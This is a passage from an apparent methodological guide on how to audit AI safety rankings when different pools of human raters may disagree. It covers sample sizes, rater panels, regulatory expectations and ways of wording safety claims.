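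A computer can do the last two steps by resampling. It draws prompts at random from the test, allowing repeats, and draws raters from each pool in the same way. It then recalculates the rates and records which model ranks as safer in each pool. After several thousand rounds, the share of rounds in which the pools rank the models differently is an estimate of the probability of a reversal.

Suppose one pool of raters flags 8% of model A's answers and 5% of model B's on 500 prompts, while another pool flags 6% of A's and 7% of B's. The estimated probability of a reversal is a little over 70%. This is too low to claim that the ranking reversed, because the second pool's one-point gap could easily be chance. An estimate near 50% often means only that one of the pools can hardly tell the models apart.

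For a longer list of models, the pairwise probabilities add up to the expected number of reversed pairs, which gives the expected agreement between the two rankings:

expected tau = 1 − 2 × (sum of the reversal probabilities) / (number of pairs)

With six models, if the probabilities that each pair reverses sum to 1.5, the expected tau is 0.8. The auditor should also shuffle the raters between the pools and repeat the calculation, as GRASP did with demographic labels. If the shuffled pools disagree as often as the real ones, the difference between the populations doesn't explain the reversals.

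### A three-point gap on 500 prompts

In the first pool, B's lead over A is 3 percentage points. Its standard error is

√(0.08 × 0.92 / 500 + 0.05 × 0.95 / 500) = 0.0156, or about 1.6 points

The lead therefore falls just short of significance at the usual 5% level, even with the original raters. If a second pool judges answers to 500 different prompts, the difference between the two gaps includes the errors of both, so its standard error rises to √2 × 1.56, or about 2.2 points. If B's lead vanished in the second population, a test of this size would detect the change only about a quarter of the time.

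To detect a 3-point change 80% of the time, the standard error has to be 3 / 2.8, or about 1.07 points. (The 2.8 is 1.96 for the significance test plus 0.84 for the 80% power.) This requires

2 × (0.08 × 0.92 + 0.05 × 0.95) × (2.8 / 0.03)² ≈ 2,100 prompts per pool

The calculation assumes that the prompts are a random sample of those the claim covers, that each answer gets one verdict, and that the verdicts are independent. It also assumes that the rates of harmful answers are similar in both pools and that the auditor tests only one pair of models. If A and B tend to fail on the same prompts, the auditor needs fewer prompts.

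A 3-point change would only bring these two models level. Going from a 3-point lead for B to a 3-point lead for A is a 6-point change, and about 530 prompts per pool would be enough to detect it. A lead that shrinks from 10 points to 7 has also changed by 3 points, but the ranking stays the same. The auditor should therefore publish the gap in each pool as well as the change.

### Why both pools should judge the same answers

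When the pools judge different answers, one pool may happen to see more of A's failures than the other. Giving them the same answers removes this source of chance, and only disagreements between the pools contribute to the error:

standard error of the change ≈ √((d_A + d_B) / number of prompts)

Here d_A is the share of A's answers on which a verdict from one pool differs from a verdict from the other, and d_B is the same share for B. If d_A is 4% and d_B is 3%, the standard error on 500 prompts falls from 2.2 points to 1.2, and the number of prompts needed to detect a 3-point change falls from about 2,100 to about 610.

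The Japanese results from the joint test of two models show the benefit of having both raters assess the same answers. The gap between the models was 7.5 points under the AI judge and 12.75 under the annotators, an increase of 5.25 points. The annotators changed 40 of the judge's 400 verdicts on one model and 19 of 400 on the other, so the increase has a standard error of about 1.9 points and is 2.7 times that size. If the judge and the annotators had assessed separate sets of answers and found the same rates, the standard error would have been 3.0 points and the increase could have been due to chance. However, the annotators could see the judge's verdicts, which probably reduced disagreement and made the estimate look more precise than it was.

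Differences among the raters within each pool also add error. Suppose the gap that individual raters perceive between A and B has a standard deviation of 3 points. With R raters in each pool, the choice of raters adds an error of 3 × √(2 / R) points, which more prompts cannot reduce. Five raters per pool would add 1.9 points, but the test allows only 1.07, so each pool needs at least 16 raters. With 40 raters per pool, about 1,000 prompts would be enough, and each rater would judge 50 answers.

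### More prompts or more raters per prompt?

An auditor who can pay for 2,000 ratings could collect one rating on each of 2,000 answers or 20 ratings on each of 100. The example below shows the effect of this choice for a single model with a harmful-answer rate of 8%, if half of the variation in verdicts comes from the prompts and half from the raters.

| Prompts | Raters per prompt | Standard error of the harmful-answer rate |
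|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1 | 0.6 points |
| 400 | 5 | 1.1 points |
| 100 | 20 | 2.0 points |

More prompts are clearly better here. Dorner and Hardt (2024) proved a similar result for classifiers, which are programs that sort items into categories. When there are only two categories, the best way to find the more accurate of two classifiers is to spend the whole budget on labeling as many items as possible, once each.

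The answer changes if the auditor wants to know how raters' opinions are divided. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) simulated comparisons between two models that label items as people would. One model's labels followed the same distribution as the human ratings, and the other's contained some random noise. The researchers varied the number of items and raters to find the fewest total ratings that could reliably identify the better model. With 30% noise and simulated ratings based on DICES, the results were as follows.

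| What the comparison measures | Total ratings | Raters per conversation | Conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often a model matches the most common human label | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |
| How closely a model matches the full spread of human labels | 500 | 80 | about 6 |
| On how many conversations one model matches that spread more closely | 1,000 | 20 | 50 |

Suppose 60% of people call a reply safe and 40% call it unsafe. A model that labels it safe 90% of the time and unsafe 10% of the time matches the most common label but not the spread, because it greatly understates how divided people are. A single rating per reply could not reveal that error.

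Six conversations would still be a poor safety test. If a chatbot gives harmful answers to 8% of prompts, a random set of six will contain no harmful answers about 61% of the time. The simulation avoids this problem because it applies noise to every conversation, while a chatbot's failures may be concentrated in a few subjects. Its models also resemble AI judges more than chatbots, so auditors shouldn't use its exact numbers to plan an audit. Pandita and colleagues had not tested their recommendations on new ratings because they could not afford to collect them.

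The simulation also treated ratings of different items as independent, although real raters usually judge many items and bring the same habits to each. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, corrected this by resampling whole raters along with items. On DICES, with 5,000 ratings and 30% noise, the lowest p-value for matching the most common label rose from 0.019 to 0.045. With 20% noise, 25,000 ratings were enough when the analysis ignored who gave them, but even 50,000, the largest number tested, were not enough when it tracked the raters.

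The same problem appeared in a dataset of social media comments that raters had judged in batches of 20. Accounting for the batches raised the number of ratings needed for several measures from 500 to 2,500. Auditors therefore need to record which rater gave each rating, under an anonymous identifier, or they will overestimate how much evidence they have.

### What this means for three to five raters

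According to *Forest vs Tree*, the habit of collecting three to five ratings per item comes from general machine learning research, not research on evaluation. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, found that even five to ten ratings are too few for many common measures. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, write that evaluators often need more than ten per item to capture the range of opinion.

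However, three to five ratings per answer can be more than necessary for estimating a harmful-answer rate, since spending the money on new prompts would usually improve the estimate more, and they are too few to show how a pool divides over a particular answer. An auditor can get both by collecting one rating per pool on most answers and 20 or more on a random subset. Spending on extra ratings instead of new prompts also reduces precision less when two pools judge the same answers, because much of the variation between prompts then cancels out.

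The number of ratings per answer is different from the number of people in the pool. If the same five people judge every answer, each answer has five ratings, but the pool still contains only five people.

With a majority vote, the size of the panel can also change the ranking. Suppose A gives 20 answers that 30% of a population would flag, and B gives four that everyone would flag. Panels drawn from that population would produce the following average results.

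| Raters on each panel | A's answers flagged | B's answers flagged | Ranked safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 4 | B |
| 3 | 4.3 | 4 | B |
| 5 | 3.3 | 4 | A |

The population, the answers and the instructions are the same in every row. Two audits, one using panels of three raters and the other panels of five, could therefore report that the ranking reversed between pools of raters with identical views. If the audits published the share of raters who flagged each answer as well as the majority verdict, readers could see that panel size caused the reversal.

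### What rules and standards ask about raters

The European Union's voluntary Code of Practice gives developers of the most advanced models one way to meet their obligations under the AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires their evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Evaluation teams need technical expertise and knowledge of the risk, which a member could show with a relevant PhD or three years' experience. The chapter's appendix on evaluations sets no minimum number of raters and doesn't require developers to disclose where raters come from or how much they agree.

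The chapter lists surveys of lay people and community consultations among the ways to gather background information on a risk. An auditor could also argue that external validity calls for a second pool of raters when a developer makes a claim about users the first pool doesn't represent.

Under the Code, a developer may skip independent outside evaluation for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an accepted reference model. To qualify, the model must score no higher than the reference on tests of general and dangerous capabilities, and there must be no known difference that would materially increase the risk. These criteria make sense for the weapons and cyberattacks that the Code covers, where danger depends heavily on what a model can do. Capability scores are less informative about harmful manipulation, another risk it names, because people can disagree about where persuasion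 becomes manipulation.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that developers may comply in other ways and that the Commission's enforcement powers begin on 2 August 2026.

In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has concentrated on automated tests. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* presents a draft guide for evaluators, on which it took comments until March 2026, and anticipates voluntary guidelines for other kinds of evaluation. In a separate report, NIST recommends a family of statistical models that could also serve an audit of raters. It demonstrates them on 22 language models and three benchmarks. An auditor could adapt the approach by adding a term to the earlier rating formula:

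log-odds that a rater flags an answer = model + prompt + rater + (model × pool)

The added term measures how much a model's standing changes from one pool to another. If it is zero for every model, both pools rank the models in the same order.

NIST (2025) also used human annotators in a pilot evaluation of AI applications. Seven people annotated 508 conversations, and four of these annotators assessed risks. The tasks were harmless stand-ins for dangerous ones, such as getting a chatbot to reveal the plot of a television series. When asked whether an application had broken its rules, annotators said yes in 29% of 630 yes-or-no answers before calibration. In the calibrated results, 18% of 267 answers were yes. The two sets may cover different conversations, so calibration may not explain the whole fall. NIST warns against comparing the applications' scores because each application had a different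 task.

The most direct advice comes from the government network behind the joint tests, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), advises evaluators to use the same criteria and graders for every model and to check automated scores against human judgments on a representative sample. The guide does not specify which humans should make those judgments, and checking an AI judge against five colleagues shows only whether it agrees with those five. It also covers mainly capability tests and excludes red teaming and tests of how models tend to behave, which produce many of the safety rankings discussed here.

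The Association for Computational Linguistics' conference checklist has asked authors to report basic demographic and geographic characteristics of their annotators. Readers can then see what kinds of people made the judgments, but not whether other people would agree. Pandita and colleagues note that it is still unclear how well conference checklists improve reproducibility.

### Is a second pool worth the cost?

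A basic audit is fairly cheap. If two pools of raters each judge two models' answers to 1,000 prompts, they produce 4,000 verdicts. At two minutes per verdict and the £9 an hour that HUMAINE paid, the raters would cost about £1,200, plus platform fees. Six models would cost about £3,600, because the cost grows with the number of models rather than the number of pairs. Physicians at £100 an hour would cost about £13,300 for two models. Translation and support for people who read disturbing material would cost extra.

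These sums are small for a leading developer but not for a university group that wants to compare ten countries. Auditors can save money by focusing on close pairs. They can also skip a pair if one model has at least as many failures as the other in every kind and severity, provided that people in both populations recognise the same failures.

AI judges can reduce the cost further. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests automated screening with periodic human review. Suppose several AI judges flag 400 of 2,000 answers. People could judge all 400 and a random 200 of the remaining 1,600, counting each of those 200 eight times. The random sample is essential because the AI judges may all miss the same harmful answers. It also makes the estimate less precise, since each harmful answer in it counts as eight.

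If even this costs too much, the developer can still publish the comparison and say which pool of raters it used. It needs a second pool only if it makes a claim about people the first pool doesn't represent.

### Whose verdict should count?

Suppose the audit finds a real conflict. Pool 1 represents 80% of a chatbot's users and pool 2 represents the other 20%.

| | Flagged by pool 1 | Flagged by pool 2 | Weighted average | Highest rate in either pool |
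|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 8% | 5% | 7.4% | 8% |
| Model B | 5% | 9% | 5.8% | 9% |

B has the lower average when the auditor weights each pool by its share of users, as post-stratification does. A is the better choice under a worst-case rule, which aims to protect whichever group fares worse. With the average, a large group can outweigh a small one that bears most of the harm. The worst-case rule avoids that, but it can let the strictest pool alone determine the choice.

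More data cannot settle which rule is right. Experts can settle a dispute about facts, while the people an insult targets usually have a better claim to be heard on it than people it doesn't affect. But a pool's ratings can also reflect prejudice. Some raters might flag a neutral answer about homosexuality as harmful, and a developer who followed those ratings would have to treat gay users worse. An audit can show that such a pool ranks the models differently without obliging anyone to adopt its ranking.

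Whoever chooses the model should announce the rule before seeing the results, because otherwise they can pick the rule that favours the model they already wanted. A company with users in both populations may not need to choose a single model, since it could offer B to one population and A to the other.

### How to word the claim

The following examples use invented results from 1,000 prompts and 40 raters per pool. A developer who has tested one pool could write:

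> Forty adults in the United States judged answers to 1,000 English health questions using the attached guidelines. They flagged 8% of model A's answers and 5% of model B's as unsafe, a difference of 3 percentage points (95% interval 0.7 to 5.3). We have not tested whether other populations would rank the models in the same order.

After testing a second pool, the developer could write:

> Forty adults in the United States and 40 in the Philippines judged the same answers to 1,000 English health questions under the same guidelines. Model B had a lower harmful-answer rate than the other model in both pools. The rates were 5% and 8% in the United States, a difference of 3 points (95% interval 0.7 to 5.3), and 6% and 10% in the Philippines, a difference of 4 points (1.5 to 6.5). We estimate a probability below 1% that the two populations would rank these models in opposite orders on similar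 questions. We have not tested other populations or languages.

If the second pool had clearly preferred A, the developer should report both results and drop the claim that either model is safer for everyone.
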